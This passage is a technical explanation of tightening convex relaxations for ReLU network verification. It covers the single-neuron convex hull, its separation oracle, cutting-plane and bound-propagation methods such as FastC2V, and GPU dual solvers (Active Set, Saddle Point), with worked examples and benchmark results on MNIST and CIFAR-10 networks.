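- y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1
- y ≤ x₁
- y ≤ x₂

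The triangle relaxation has the same two lower sides as the hull but only one upper side, y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is the average of the hull's two upper sides. It therefore contains the point x = (1, 0), y = 1/2 that gave the bound of −0.25. The hull excludes this point because y ≤ x₂ requires y = 0 there.

### The lifted form: one inequality per subset of inputs

Let y = max(0, w·x + b) be any unstable neuron with d inputs, each within known limits. For input i, let Lᵢ be the end of its range where wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and Uᵢ the end where it is largest. If wᵢ is negative, Lᵢ is greater than Uᵢ.

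Every point of the hull is a weighted average of a point where the neuron is off and a point where it is on. Let z be the weight of the "on" point. Then x = x⁰ + x¹, where x⁰ is (1 − z) times the "off" point's input and x¹ is z times the "on" point's input. Only the "on" point contributes to the output, so y = w·x¹ + bz.

Each requirement on the two points becomes a constraint on y:

- The "on" point has a non-negative pre-activation, which gives y ≥ 0.
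- The "off" point has a pre-activation of at most zero, so w·x⁰ + b(1 − z) ≤ 0. The left-hand side equals v − y, which gives y ≥ v.
- The "on" point lies in the input box, so wᵢxᵢ¹ ≤ wᵢUᵢz for each input.
- The "off" point lies in the input box, so wᵢxᵢ¹ ≤ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z)) for each input.

The last two requirements limit each term of w·x¹ separately. For given x and z, the output can therefore be as large as the following limit, but no larger:

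y ≤ bz + Σᵢ min( wᵢUᵢz, wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z)) ).

(The box also limits y from below, but Anderson and colleagues show that y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v already imply those limits.) To write the upper limit as linear constraints, list every way of choosing one of the two terms for each input. Let I be the set of inputs for which the choice is the second term. This gives one inequality for each of the 2ᵈ subsets I:

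y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z)) + (b + Σ_{i∉I} wᵢUᵢ)z.

This is called the lifted form of the hull because it has the additional variable z. Its inequalities include those of the Big-M relaxation. The inequality is y ≤ uz when I is empty and y ≤ v − l(1 − z) when I contains every input, where the bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic. In the running example, the four inequalities are y ≤ z, y ≤ x₁, y ≤ x₂ and y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − z.

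Anderson and colleagues proved that the lifted form is ideal, meaning that z is 0 or 1 at every corner of its feasible set, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron over a box of inputs can be tighter. They also proved that removing any of the inequalities would enlarge the feasible set. They derived similar families of inequalities for leaky ReLUs, max pooling, and categorical inputs.

A solver could avoid the exponentially many constraints by keeping the copies x⁰ as variables in the linear program. This extended formulation is just as tight and has few constraints per neuron, but every neuron needs its own copy of all its inputs, so a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each would add 10,000 variables. When Anderson and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 ReLUs, Gurobi could not solve even the linear relaxation within 30 minutes.

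### The separation oracle

The form with the minima also shows how to find the most violated inequality. Suppose a linear program returns a point with inputs x, output y and weight z. All 2ᵈ inequalities have the same left-hand side, so the most violated one has the smallest right-hand side. The right-hand side is a sum with one term per input, so the solver can minimise it one input at a time:

1. For each input, put i in I if wᵢxᵢ < wᵢ(Lᵢ(1 − z) + Uᵢz).
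2. Compute the right-hand side of the inequality for I.
3. If y exceeds it, return this inequality. Otherwise, report that the point satisfies the whole family.

This separation oracle makes one comparison per input, so its running time is linear in d even though the family contains exponentially many inequalities. The comparison places an input in I when its relative position between its bounds, (xᵢ − Lᵢ)/(Uᵢ − Lᵢ), is below z.

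In the running example, the triangle relaxation's minimiser is x = (1, 0) with z = 1/2 and y = 1/2. The relative positions of the two inputs are 1 and 0, so the set I contains only the second input. The oracle returns y ≤ x₂, which the point violates by 1/2.

### The projected form

In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the same hull without z. Their inequalities involve only the neuron's inputs and output, so bound propagation can use them too.

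To construct one, start with every input at Lᵢ, where the neuron is off, and move the inputs to Uᵢ one at a time in some order. The pre-activation rises from l to u. At some step, moving an input h raises it from a negative value to zero or more. Let I be the set of inputs that have not yet moved, and let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation just after this step. The inequality is

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h).

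The right-hand side is the linear function that matches the neuron's output at every corner along this path. The inputs that move before h have no effect because the neuron is still off. Moving h turns the neuron on and raises its output from 0 to ℓ(I), so each later input adds its full contribution.

Different orders can give the same inequality, because only the set I and the input h matter. Each pair (I, h) corresponds to one edge of the input box along which the neuron switches on. Counting these edges, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that a neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d such inequalities and at most

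⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. Both limits are attainable. If every weight is 1 and every input lies between 0 and 1, a bias of −1/2 gives the minimum and a bias of −⌈d/2⌉ gives the maximum. The maximum is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Finding the tightest of these inequalities at a given x is a fractional knapsack problem. Let the size of input i be wᵢ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ), the most it can add to the pre-activation. We choose inputs with a total size of u, taking a fraction of an input if necessary, to minimize the size-weighted sum of their relative positions. The solver takes inputs in order of relative position, lowest first. The inputs it takes whole form I, and the first one that does not fit whole is h. With sorting, this takes O(d log d) time, and a weighted-median algorithm reduces it to linear time.

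This also shows when the hull improves on the triangle. If l and u come from interval arithmetic, the triangle's upper limit on y is u times the size-weighted average relative position of all the inputs. The hull's limit is u times the same average over only the inputs that the knapsack procedure takes, which have the lowest positions. The two limits are equal when all the inputs have the same relative position, and otherwise the hull's is lower. At x = (1, 0) in the running example, the triangle's limit is 1/2, from averaging the positions 1 and 0, and the hull's limit is 0, from the second input alone.

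### How the gain grows with the number of inputs

The gap between the two limits can grow linearly with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues take a neuron that adds an even number d of inputs, each between −γ and γ, and set the inputs alternately to γ and −γ. The sum is 0, so the neuron outputs 0. This point is a corner of the box, so the hull allows only y = 0. The triangle, with l = −γd and u = γd, allows any y from 0 to γd/2. The running example is the case d = 2 and γ = 1/2, after subtracting 1/2 from each input.

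In this construction, the neuron's range grows at the same rate as the gap, so the gap is always half of the neuron's largest possible output. At the centre of the box, all relative positions are 1/2 and the hull is no tighter than the triangle. The gain in a real network therefore depends on where the relaxation's minimiser lies. In the running example, it lies at a corner where the triangle is weakest.

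### The primal cutting-plane loop

With the oracle, an ordinary LP solver can use the hull without listing all its inequalities:

1. Solve the linear program for the triangle relaxation.
2. At the solution, call the oracle for every unstable neuron.
3. Add the most violated inequality for each neuron that has one. These are the cuts.
4. Solve the program again, starting from the previous solution's basis, and return to step 2. Stop when the bound is positive, when no neuron has a violated inequality, or after a fixed number of rounds.

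A basis records which constraints determine the current corner of the feasible set. Adding a cut makes that corner infeasible, but the old multipliers still give a valid dual solution if the new cut's multiplier is set to zero. The dual simplex method can continue from that solution instead of starting again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that, for this reason, the linear programs after the first generally took less time to solve.

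In the running example, the loop proves the property in one round, without splitting the neuron. The triangle relaxation gives −0.25 at x = (1, 0), and the oracle returns the cut y ≤ x₂. The new program minimises 0.25 + x₂ − y with this cut added, which prevents x₂ − y from being negative, so the minimum is 0.25, the same as the network's true minimum.

Cuts remove only points that the network cannot produce, so the bound is valid after every round and never gets worse. Because the oracle is fast, the ellipsoid method can in theory solve the complete relaxation in polynomial time if the weights and biases are rational. Solvers in practice use the simplex method and stop after a few rounds.

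Anderson and colleagues tested a few rounds of their cuts on the MNIST network described above, using 100 pairs of an image and a rival class and allowing each pixel to change by up to 10/256. They compared their cuts with the general-purpose cuts that Gurobi generates for any mixed-integer program. The bounds are upper limits, before any branching, on the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, so smaller is better.

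| Method | Mean bound | Mean time | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cuts | 302.0 | 3.1 s | – |
| Big-M with single-neuron cuts | 255.0 | 8.1 s | 15.4% |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts | 246.9 | 612.7 s | 18.1% |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts, 15-second limit | 290.2 | 15.0 s | 3.8% |

The single-neuron cuts gave most of the improvement in about 1/75 of the time. Gurobi called the oracle only a few times, so more rounds might have tightened the bound further. But a proof requires a value below zero, and all these averages are far above zero.

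On a smaller network, they ran the full mixed-integer search with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Gurobi with its own cuts left 79 of the 100 problems unfinished and took 1,233 seconds on average. With the single-neuron cuts instead, it averaged 174 seconds. Both averages include runs that reached the limit. In the longer version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues trained a network of the same size with a penalty on large weights. On that network, the average fell from 435 to 9 seconds, partly because nearly three quarters of the neurons were stable.

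### Why the intermediate bounds have to stay

The hull is the tightest relaxation of a neuron when all we know about its inputs is that they lie in a box. But a verifier usually has more information, because its intermediate bounds l and u may come from a linear program or from bound propagation through all the earlier layers. The original lifted form does not use these bounds, and its two Big-M inequalities instead contain the limits from interval arithmetic over the previous layer, which can be much looser.

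De Palma and colleagues show that the hull can then be worse than the triangle. Their network extends the two-neuron example from the first section, with y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1). Its output is

p = 2·max(0, 2y₂ − y₁ − 2) − max(0, y₂ − 2y₁).

As before, interval arithmetic limits y₂ − 2y₁ to 3 and a linear program limits it to 2.25. The hull with interval limits gives a lower bound of −1.2857 on p. The triangle relaxation with the linear program's limits gives −1.2273, which is tighter. Using both sets of constraints gives about −1.066, close to the true minimum of −1.

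The solution is to keep the triangle or Big-M constraints, with the best available l and u, alongside the cuts. De Palma and colleagues proved that the lifted form needs no other change to account for these better bounds. In the derivation above, requiring the "on" point's pre-activation to be at most u gives y ≤ uz, and requiring the "off" point's pre-activation to be at least l gives y ≤ v − l(1 − z). These are the two Big-M inequalities with the better bounds, and the family of cuts stays the same. The cutting-plane loop keeps these constraints automatically because it starts from the triangle relaxation and only adds to it.

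### FastC2V: replacing lines in bound propagation

The loop still needs an LP solver. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also designed FastC2V ("cut-to-verify"), which uses the cuts within bound propagation. It starts from DeepPoly, a propagation method that chooses its lower lines by essentially the same area rule as CROWN. Propagation allows only one upper line per neuron, so a cut has to replace the triangle's upper side instead of joining it. To get an upper bound on a neuron's pre-activation or on the output, FastC2V takes these steps:

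1. Run the usual backward pass. It gives a bound and the input at which the final linear function reaches that bound.
2. Starting from that input, run a forward pass that gives each neuron the value on the line that the backward pass used for it. The result is a complete solution of the propagation method's relaxation.
3. Call the oracle for each unstable neuron at this solution. If it returns a violated inequality, use that inequality as the neuron's upper line.
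4. Repeat the backward pass with the new lines, and keep the better of the two bounds.

For a lower bound, the algorithm does the same with the signs reversed. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of weights. In the running example, FastC2V replaces DeepPoly's upper line with y ≤ x₂. This raises the bound from −0.25 to 0.25, which proves the property.

A slightly larger example from the paper has a second layer. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the neurons are

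- y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 1)
- y₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x₁)
- y₃ = max(0, y₂ − 1.5y₁ + 0.5)

The task is to find an upper bound on y₂ + y₃ + 1. DeepPoly gives a bound of 4, attained at x = (−1, −1), where the forward pass gives y₁ = 1, y₂ = 1.5 and y₃ = 1.5. At this point the oracle returns the inequality y₃ ≤ 2 − (2/3)y₁, which limits y₃ to 4/3. The second backward pass uses this inequality as the upper bound on y₃ and gives 23/6, or about 3.83, which is still above the true maximum of 3.

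A replacement can also make the bound worse, so step 4 keeps the better result. A cut is tighter than the triangle's upper side near the point that violated it but can be looser elsewhere, and the backward pass may then find a different worst input. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest that this is why repeating the replacement did not improve their results, and they used only one round in their experiments.

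### Results on the ERAN networks

OptC2V is the LP-based counterpart of FastC2V. It computes intermediate bounds for each neuron in network order, using three rounds of cuts. It discards the cuts after each bound and generates new ones for the next, because each bound has a different objective. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared FastC2V and OptC2V with their counterparts without cuts, which are respectively DeepPoly and a linear program over the triangle relaxation for every neuron ("LP" below). The LP baseline is essentially LP-ALL, so its results show the best the triangle relaxation can do.

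The tests used networks from ERAN, a public collection, and the first 1,000 test images for each network, excluding those it misclassified. The network 6x100 has five layers of 100 ReLUs and one of ten, and the other fully connected networks follow the same pattern. All the methods ran on a CPU, with Gurobi as the LP solver, and bounded one neuron at a time. Each cell gives the number of images verified and the average time per image. The ceiling is the number of images for which a gradient attack found no adversarial example.

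| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | LP | OptC2V | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 0.026 | 160, 0.7 s | 279, 8.7 s | 201, 50.5 s | 429, 136.7 s | 842 |
| MNIST 9x100 | 0.026 | 182, 1.4 s | 269, 19.3 s | 223, 385.6 s | 384, 759.4 s | 820 |
| MNIST 6x200 | 0.015 | 292, 2.4 s | 477, 25.2 s | 344, 218.2 s | 601, 402.8 s | 901 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 0.015 | 259, 5.6 s | 392, 57.2 s | 307, 2,824.7 s | 528, 3,450.7 s | 911 |
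| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 162, 0.9 s | 274, 5.3 s | 242, 23.1 s | 436, 55.4 s | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 652, 7.4 s | 691, 16.3 s | 743, 24.9 s | 771, 102.0 s | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359, 2.8 s | 390, 15.3 s | 373, 38.1 s | 398, 104.8 s | 482 |

On 6x100, OptC2V's cuts raised the number of images that linear programming could verify from 201 to 429. OptC2V took 2.7 times as long as the LP on this network, about four times as long on ConvBig, and between 1.2 and 2.8 times as long on the others. On 6x100, it failed to verify 413 images that the attack also failed to break. Some of these may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. The rest are robust, but three rounds of single-neuron cuts cannot verify them.

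FastC2V verified more images than the LP on six of the seven networks and was always faster. On 9x200, it took less than a minute per image, while the LP took 47 minutes. This is strong evidence that the choice of relaxation can matter more than solving it exactly. The LP finds the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation for every neuron. FastC2V only runs two backward passes per bound over a relaxation with two lines per neuron, but using one well-chosen cut per neuron more than compensated for this.

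ConvBig, a 48,064-unit network trained with DiffAI to make it easier to verify, is the exception. FastC2V verified 691 images there, while the LP verified 743 and took only about nine seconds longer per image. The LP was probably fast because interval arithmetic first identifies the stable neurons, and convolutional networks have many of them. FastC2V may have verified fewer images because it keeps one lower line per neuron, whereas the LP keeps both lower sides of the triangle. Adding the cuts to the full LP, as OptC2V does, still raised the number of verified images to 771.

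On five of the seven networks, OptC2V also verified more images than kPoly, a method that relaxes several neurons jointly. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues deliberately kept both their methods simple. They suggest using OptC2V in the early layers, where tighter bounds matter most, and FastC2V in the later ones. They also expect to save time by adding fewer cuts and bounding the neurons of each layer in parallel.

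The convolutional networks contain very small weights, which made the linear programs numerically unstable. Gurobi's solutions were imprecise, and some of the programs even became infeasible, which is impossible in exact arithmetic because the network's own values satisfy every constraint. To reduce the problem, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set every weight or computed bound below 10⁻⁵ to zero for the two LP-based methods. They acknowledge that these methods therefore solve only an approximation of the original problem.

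The LP and OptC2V counts on those three networks therefore lack the strict proof for the original networks that a bound accounting for rounding would give. Neumaier and Shcherbina's repair could supply that proof, because it turns any non-negative multipliers into a valid bound. A verifier could take the multipliers from the simplified program and evaluate them on constraints built from the original weights. It would have to do this for every intermediate bound as well as the output, and also round the cuts' coefficients safely.

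## The Active Set solver: adding dual variables as they are needed

The cutting-plane loop re-solves a linear program after every round of cuts, and standard LP solvers are slow on deep networks. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma, Behl et al., 2021) therefore moves the search for cuts to the dual. Its solver, Active Set, improves the dual multipliers by supergradient ascent on a GPU and, every few hundred steps, adds multipliers for the cuts that the current solution violates most. Like the dual solvers for the triangle relaxation, it gives a valid lower bound at every step, but its bounds can exceed that relaxation's minimum.

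### Why the earlier duals do not carry over

A Lagrangian dual has one multiplier for each constraint moved into the objective. In the lifted form of the single-neuron hull, a neuron with d inputs has one upper-limit constraint for each of the 2ᵈ subsets of its inputs, so the full dual has 2ᵈ multipliers for these constraints. No solver can store them all for a neuron with 100 inputs. But a multiplier of zero has no effect on the Lagrangian, and weak duality holds for any non-negative multipliers. A solver can therefore keep a small active set of multipliers, treat the rest as zero, and still get valid bounds.

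The inner minimisation is harder to rescue. Both earlier duals are fast because their inner problems have closed-form solutions, and De Palma and colleagues show that neither dual keeps this advantage on the hull:

- **The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues** puts separate prices on the affine equations and the ReLU equations. To capture the hull, it would probably have to price them together, as y = max(0, w·x + b). Each of these terms depends on all of a neuron's inputs at once, so the minimisation no longer splits into one small problem per neuron or per layer. According to De Palma and colleagues, the solver would have to solve a linear program exactly for every step and every valid bound.
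- **Lagrangian Decomposition** would keep the hull inside each block. With triangles, solving a block only means comparing three corners for each neuron. With the hull, each block is a linear program with exponentially many constraints.

### A dual that keeps only the ranges

Active Set restores the closed form by moving every constraint that links one variable to another into the objective, weighted by a dual variable. The remaining constraints keep the input in the set C, each post-activation y within its bounds, and each z between 0 and 1, where z is the degree to which a neuron is active.

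Take one unstable neuron with inputs x (the previous layer's post-activations), pre-activation v = w·x + b and output y. Write the cut for a subset I as y ≤ r_I(x, z), where r_I is the right-hand side from the previous section. The neuron's multipliers, all non-negative, are

- λ for y ≥ v
- β₀ for y ≤ uz
- β₁ for y ≤ v − l(1 − z)
- β_I for each cut y ≤ r_I(x, z).

Together they add these terms to the objective:

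λ(v − y) + β₀(y − uz) + β₁(y − v + l(1 − z)) + Σ_I β_I(y − r_I(x, z)).

The solver replaces v by w·x + b, which leaves an expression linear in every variable. As in the earlier duals, it then sets each hidden variable to one end of its range according to the sign of its coefficient. For the network's input, it minimises a linear function over C, which is easy for a box or a Euclidean ball.

The coefficient of z is

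−(β₀u + β₁l + Σ_I β_I v_I),

where v_I is the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their Lᵢ ends and the others are at their Uᵢ ends. The coefficient of y has two parts. The neuron's own constraints contribute β₀ + β₁ + Σ_I β_I − λ. Each neuron that y feeds in the next layer contributes the connecting weight times that neuron's λ, minus its β₁, minus the sum of its β_I over the subsets I that contain y. In the last hidden layer, y's weight in the network output takes the place of this second part.

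To evaluate these formulas, the solver uses only the ordinary weight matrices for the Big-M multipliers, but for each cut it needs a version of the matrix with the weights outside I set to zero.

### Starting from Big-M

When the active set contains no cuts, each hidden neuron has three multipliers, λ, β₀ and β₁. This gives a dual of the Big-M relaxation, and the dual's best value equals the minimum of the triangle relaxation. De Palma and colleagues use this dual both as a standalone solver and as the first stage of Active Set. The solver starts with all the multipliers at zero, which gives the interval bound.

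The full algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the Big-M solver for a fixed number of iterations.
2. At the current multipliers, find the values of x, y and z that minimise the Lagrangian, using the signs of the coefficients.
3. If it is time to add cuts, call the separation oracle at this point for every neuron. Add the multiplier of each cut it returns to the active set, with a starting value of zero.
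4. Compute the supergradient, whose entries are the constraint violations at the point from step 2.
5. Move the multipliers with Adam, an update rule from network training that adapts the step size of each variable to its past gradients. Reset any negative multiplier to zero.
6. Return to step 2, or stop and report the value of the dual at the final multipliers.

A new cut's multiplier starts at zero, so adding the cut does not change the bound, but later steps can raise the bound by adjusting the multiplier. The Big-M multipliers stay in the problem throughout, so the restricted dual's optimum is never below the triangle's minimum. FastC2V, which replaces the triangle's upper side with a cut, lacks this property.

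### Choosing the cut with the largest supergradient

Out of exponentially many multipliers, Active Set picks the one with the largest supergradient entry. This rule is greedy, since it uses the slope of the dual in each multiplier's direction to estimate how much that multiplier could raise the bound in the short term.

The rule ranks 2ᵈ entries for each neuron, but De Palma and colleagues proved that one call to the separation oracle finds the largest. The supergradient entry for β_I is y − r_I(x, z), evaluated at the current minimiser. This is the violation of the cut for I, so the largest entry belongs to the most violated cut, which the oracle returns. One call for a whole layer adds one new multiplier per neuron.

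### The running example: a proof before the optimum

In the running example, where y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and p = 0.25 + x₂ − y, the two Big-M limits are y ≤ z and y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − z. Their average is the triangle's upper side, y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. The Big-M dual reaches its maximum of −0.25 when λ = 0 and β₀ = β₁ = 1/2.

At these multipliers, the inner minimisation gives x = (1, 0). The coefficients of y and z are both zero, so any values in their ranges are equally good. De Palma and colleagues' formula picks the largest value when there is a tie, which gives y = 1 and z = 1. The oracle then returns the cut y ≤ x₂, which this point violates by 1.

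Now put a weight of β on the cut and 1 − β on the triangle's upper side, which means (1 − β)/2 on each Big-M limit. The Lagrangian is

0.25 + x₂ − y + β(y − x₂) + (1 − β)(y − (x₁ + x₂)/2) = 0.25 + (1 − β)(x₂ − x₁)/2.

For β between 0 and 1, its minimum over the box is at x = (1, 0), so the bound is

−0.25 + β/2.

At β = 0 this is the triangle's bound, and at β = 1 it is 0.25, the network's true minimum. The bound is positive when β exceeds 1/2, so the solver can stop just past halfway to the optimum with a complete proof. FastC2V sets β = 1 directly here, because replacing the triangle's upper side with the cut puts all the weight on the cut.

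Active Set finds these weights less directly, by supergradient steps on β₀, β₁ and β. With plain steps of size 0.1 instead of Adam, the first step raises β and β₁ together and lowers the bound to −0.35. The following steps correct β₁ and β₀. After 18 steps, β is 0.6, the two Big-M multipliers are both 0.2, and the bound is 0.05, which proves the property. The temporary drop shows that a large supergradient entry does not guarantee an immediate improvement.

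### Why the solver does not wait for convergence

The primal loop calls the oracle at the optimum of each linear program, whereas Active Set calls it at the point that minimises the Lagrangian. This point may not be an optimal solution of the relaxation, even when the multipliers are optimal.

In the running example, the linear program's optimum is x = (1, 0) with y = z = 1/2. At the best Big-M multipliers, the Lagrangian's minimiser has the same x but y = z = 1, which is infeasible because it violates the constraint y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − z. More iterations on the current multipliers would therefore not make the oracle's input match the point that the primal loop uses. The two points lead to the same cut here, but in general they can lead to different ones.

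Active Set adds cuts after a fixed number of iterations. It can add several cuts per neuron each time by calling the oracle in successive iterations, since the minimiser changes as the multipliers change. In their experiments, De Palma and colleagues added two cuts per neuron every 450 iterations, up to seven.

They note that a modified solver could recover the primal optimum after the dual converges, then add the cuts that this optimum violates most. Active Set would then follow the primal loop and converge to the minimum of the full hull relaxation. The practical version gives up this guarantee because dual solvers are mainly used to reach good bounds quickly.

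De Palma and colleagues compared adding cuts every 300, 450 or 600 iterations, with the same limit of seven cuts and the same total time. The bounds differed only slightly, and the gaps shrank as the time budget grew. Adding cuts earlier tended to give slightly better bounds, which suggests that the oracle picks useful cuts well before the multipliers converge.

### Time and memory

Both the time per iteration and the memory grow in proportion to the size of the active set. With seven cuts, a neuron has ten multipliers, compared with three for Big-M and one for Lagrangian Decomposition. The multipliers take little space, but the solver also has to record which inputs belong to I for every cut. In a fully connected layer, storing one cut per neuron requires a mask as large as the layer's weight matrix. Different bounds need different cuts, so the memory also grows with the number of bounds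 in a batch.

Storing these masks takes a lot of memory on wide networks. De Palma and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, where one mask between the hidden layers has 49 million entries. Active Set could fit only one cut per neuron in the memory of an Nvidia Titan Xp GPU, and its bounds were looser on average than those from Gurobi with one cut per neuron. The Saddle Point solver, from the same paper, avoids storing the cuts individually.

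On smaller networks, the solver can use a GPU's parallelism in the same three ways as the earlier dual solvers. It can bound all the neurons in a layer together, batch many branch-and-bound subproblems, and run most of its matrix operations with the fast GPU code in deep learning software.

### Masked convolutions

Cuts do not fit the standard GPU code for convolutional layers, which applies the same filter at every position in an image. A cut keeps only the weights of the inputs in I, and the oracle chooses I separately for each neuron, so the filter effectively changes from one position to the next. De Palma and colleagues call the resulting operations masked forward and backward passes. For a fully connected layer, masking only requires multiplying the weight matrix entry by entry by a mask of zeros and ones.

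One way to handle a convolutional layer would be to write it out as a full matrix and mask that, but the matrix would consist mostly of zeros and repeated weights. De Palma and colleagues instead rearrange the image:

1. Copy the values under the filter at each position into a column. This is called unfolding the image.
2. For the forward pass, multiply each value in a column by the matching filter weight and mask entry, and add up the products. Each output has its own mask.
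3. For the backward pass, multiply the filter weights, the mask and the values coming back from the next layer, and add up the products over the output channels. Then fold the columns back into the shape of the image, adding the values where the patches overlap.

In the first layer of the paper's "Wide" CIFAR-10 network, the input has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and each filter covers 48 of them. The layer has 4,096 outputs, so the masks for one cut per neuron have about 197,000 entries, while the full matrix would have 12.6 million. This reduces both memory and arithmetic by a factor of 64. In the second layer, where each filter covers 256 of 4,096 values, the factor is 16.

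Masked passes still take longer than ordinary convolutions, which can reuse one set of filter weights at every position. In the experiments below, 500 Big-M iterations followed by 80 Active Set iterations took about the same time as 850 Big-M iterations, so each Active Set iteration took about as long as four Big-M iterations.

### Bounds on CIFAR-10

The main test in the extended paper by De Palma and colleagues used the first 2,567 CIFAR-10 test images and a network with the Wide architecture. They trained the network with standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), without any measure to make it robust. For each image, the methods computed an upper limit on how far each of the nine wrong classes could score above the correct one. A negative limit proves that the network never scores that class above the correct one.

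The preprint gives 5/255 as the most each pixel could change, but the journal version gives 1.125/255 for the same experiment. For a second network, the conference paper gives 12/255 and the journal version 2.7/255. Both journal figures are 0.225 times the earlier ones, so the earlier ones probably refer to pixel values after normalisation. If so, the real perturbations were much smaller than the earlier figures suggest.

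All methods used the same quick intermediate bounds, taking the tighter of interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's method for each neuron. The dual solvers ran on one Titan Xp GPU, and Gurobi ran on four cores of an i7-6850K CPU. Gurobi solved either the triangle relaxation alone or the Big-M relaxation followed by a second linear program that added the most violated cut for each neuron. De Palma and colleagues stopped at one cut per neuron because solving the linear programs repeatedly took so long.

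Without cuts, the Big-M solver and the proximal solver for Lagrangian Decomposition both came close to Gurobi's triangle bounds in about a tenth of the time. Given equal time, the Big-M solver produced slightly better bounds on average, which surprised De Palma and colleagues. It is also simpler, since it needs no quadratic penalty or inner solver.

Switching from Big-M to Active Set improved the bounds at every budget:

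- **80 iterations.** After 500 Big-M iterations, 80 iterations of Active Set gave markedly better bounds than continuing with Big-M for the same total time. Many of them were already well past the convex relaxation barrier.
- **600 iterations.** The bounds were better on average than Gurobi's with one cut per neuron, and took about one twentieth of the time.
- **1,050 and 1,650 iterations.** With about two and four times the time budget of the 600-iteration run, Active Set improved significantly on Gurobi's bounds. By these figures, it still needed only about a tenth and a fifth of Gurobi's time.

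Active Set could beat Gurobi's bounds because the two methods solved different problems. Gurobi found the exact optimum with one cut per neuron, while Active Set found approximate multipliers for up to seven cuts per neuron. More rounds of cuts would have tightened Gurobi's bounds too, but would have required solving more linear programs. The experiment is therefore evidence of what each method can achieve in a given time, not of how close either comes to the minimum of the full hull relaxation.

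The GPU explains only part of the difference in speed. De Palma and colleagues also ran 600 iterations of Active Set on four CPU cores, and on this benchmark it still produced better bounds than Gurobi with one cut, in less time. This is a fairer comparison of the algorithms than the GPU runs, even though Active Set is designed for GPUs. According to the documentation for OVAL, the research group's open-source verification framework, the dual algorithms outperform the Gurobi-based solvers on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons.

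Two further experiments show that the benefit depends on the network. On an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, Active Set again beat Gurobi's one-cut bounds in a fraction of the time, but by a smaller margin on average. On an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with Wong and Kolter's method to be easy to verify, Active Set needed 2,500 iterations to match the relative improvement it had reached in 600 on CIFAR-10. Gurobi's bounds also improved less when it added a cut, so the limit lay partly in the relaxation. The hull improves bounds less on a network whose training has already made looser bounds fairly tight.

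### Random cuts barely help

To test the selection rule, De Palma and colleagues replaced the oracle with uniform random sampling from all possible subsets I and left the rest of the solver unchanged. On the SGD-trained network, random cuts improved only marginally on the triangle relaxation at all three budgets (600, 1,050 and 1,650 iterations), while the oracle's cuts improved on it substantially.

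A short calculation explains why. Each input belongs to exactly half of the 2ᵈ subsets, so averaging r_I(x, z) over all of them gives each input half of its contribution from each of the two possible terms. If l and u come from interval arithmetic, the total is

½·uz + ½·(v − l(1 − z)),

which is the average of the two Big-M limits. In the running example, the four limits z, x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − z have the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, the triangle's upper side. A randomly chosen cut is therefore, on average, no tighter than the constraints that the solver already has.

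With many inputs of similar size, most random cuts also lie close to this average, because the differences between individual inputs tend to cancel out. The useful cuts are the rare ones that take the smaller term for nearly every input. The solver would be unlikely to draw one by chance, even in thousands of attempts, whereas the oracle finds the best one directly.

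## The Saddle Point solver: all constraints in linear memory

Active Set stores a mask for every cut, so GPU memory limits how many cuts it can use and therefore how tight its bounds can get. De Palma and colleagues designed a second solver, Saddle Point, that works on the same dual problem without this limit. It can assign a nonzero multiplier to any of the exponentially many constraints, but it stores only a few running totals per neuron, and the number of totals does not grow as it iterates.

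### Four totals in place of 2ᵈ multipliers

Take one neuron with d inputs xᵢ, output y and weight z for its "on" phase. It has one multiplier β_I for each upper limit y ≤ r_I(x, z), counting the two Big-M limits as the cases where I is empty or contains every input. Together they add Σ_I β_I(y − r_I(x, z)) to the Lagrangian. Each r_I is linear in the inputs and in z, so after collecting terms the multipliers appear only in four kinds of total:

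- Σ_I β_I, which multiplies y
- for each input i, wᵢ times the sum of β_I over the subsets that contain i, which multiplies −xᵢ
- Σ_I β_I·(Σ_{i∈I} wᵢLᵢ), which multiplies 1 − z
- Σ_I β_I·(b + Σ_{i∉I} wᵢUᵢ), which multiplies −z.

For the two Big-M limits, the better intermediate bounds l and u replace the interval limits in the last two totals. An input usually feeds many neurons, but only the sum of its coefficients matters, so the second total takes one number per input, not one per connection. The solver therefore stores four numbers per neuron in place of 2ᵈ. (The formula that De Palma and colleagues print for the last total sums over the inputs in I. Their own Lagrangian has the inputs outside I, so this looks like a slip.)

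In the running example, where y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and p = 0.25 + x₂ − y, a multiplier of 1/2 on each Big-M limit adds y − (x₁ + x₂)/2 to the objective. A multiplier of 1/2 on each of the cuts y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂ adds the same expression. All four totals agree, so the bound is the same, and the solver does not need to record which multipliers produced it.

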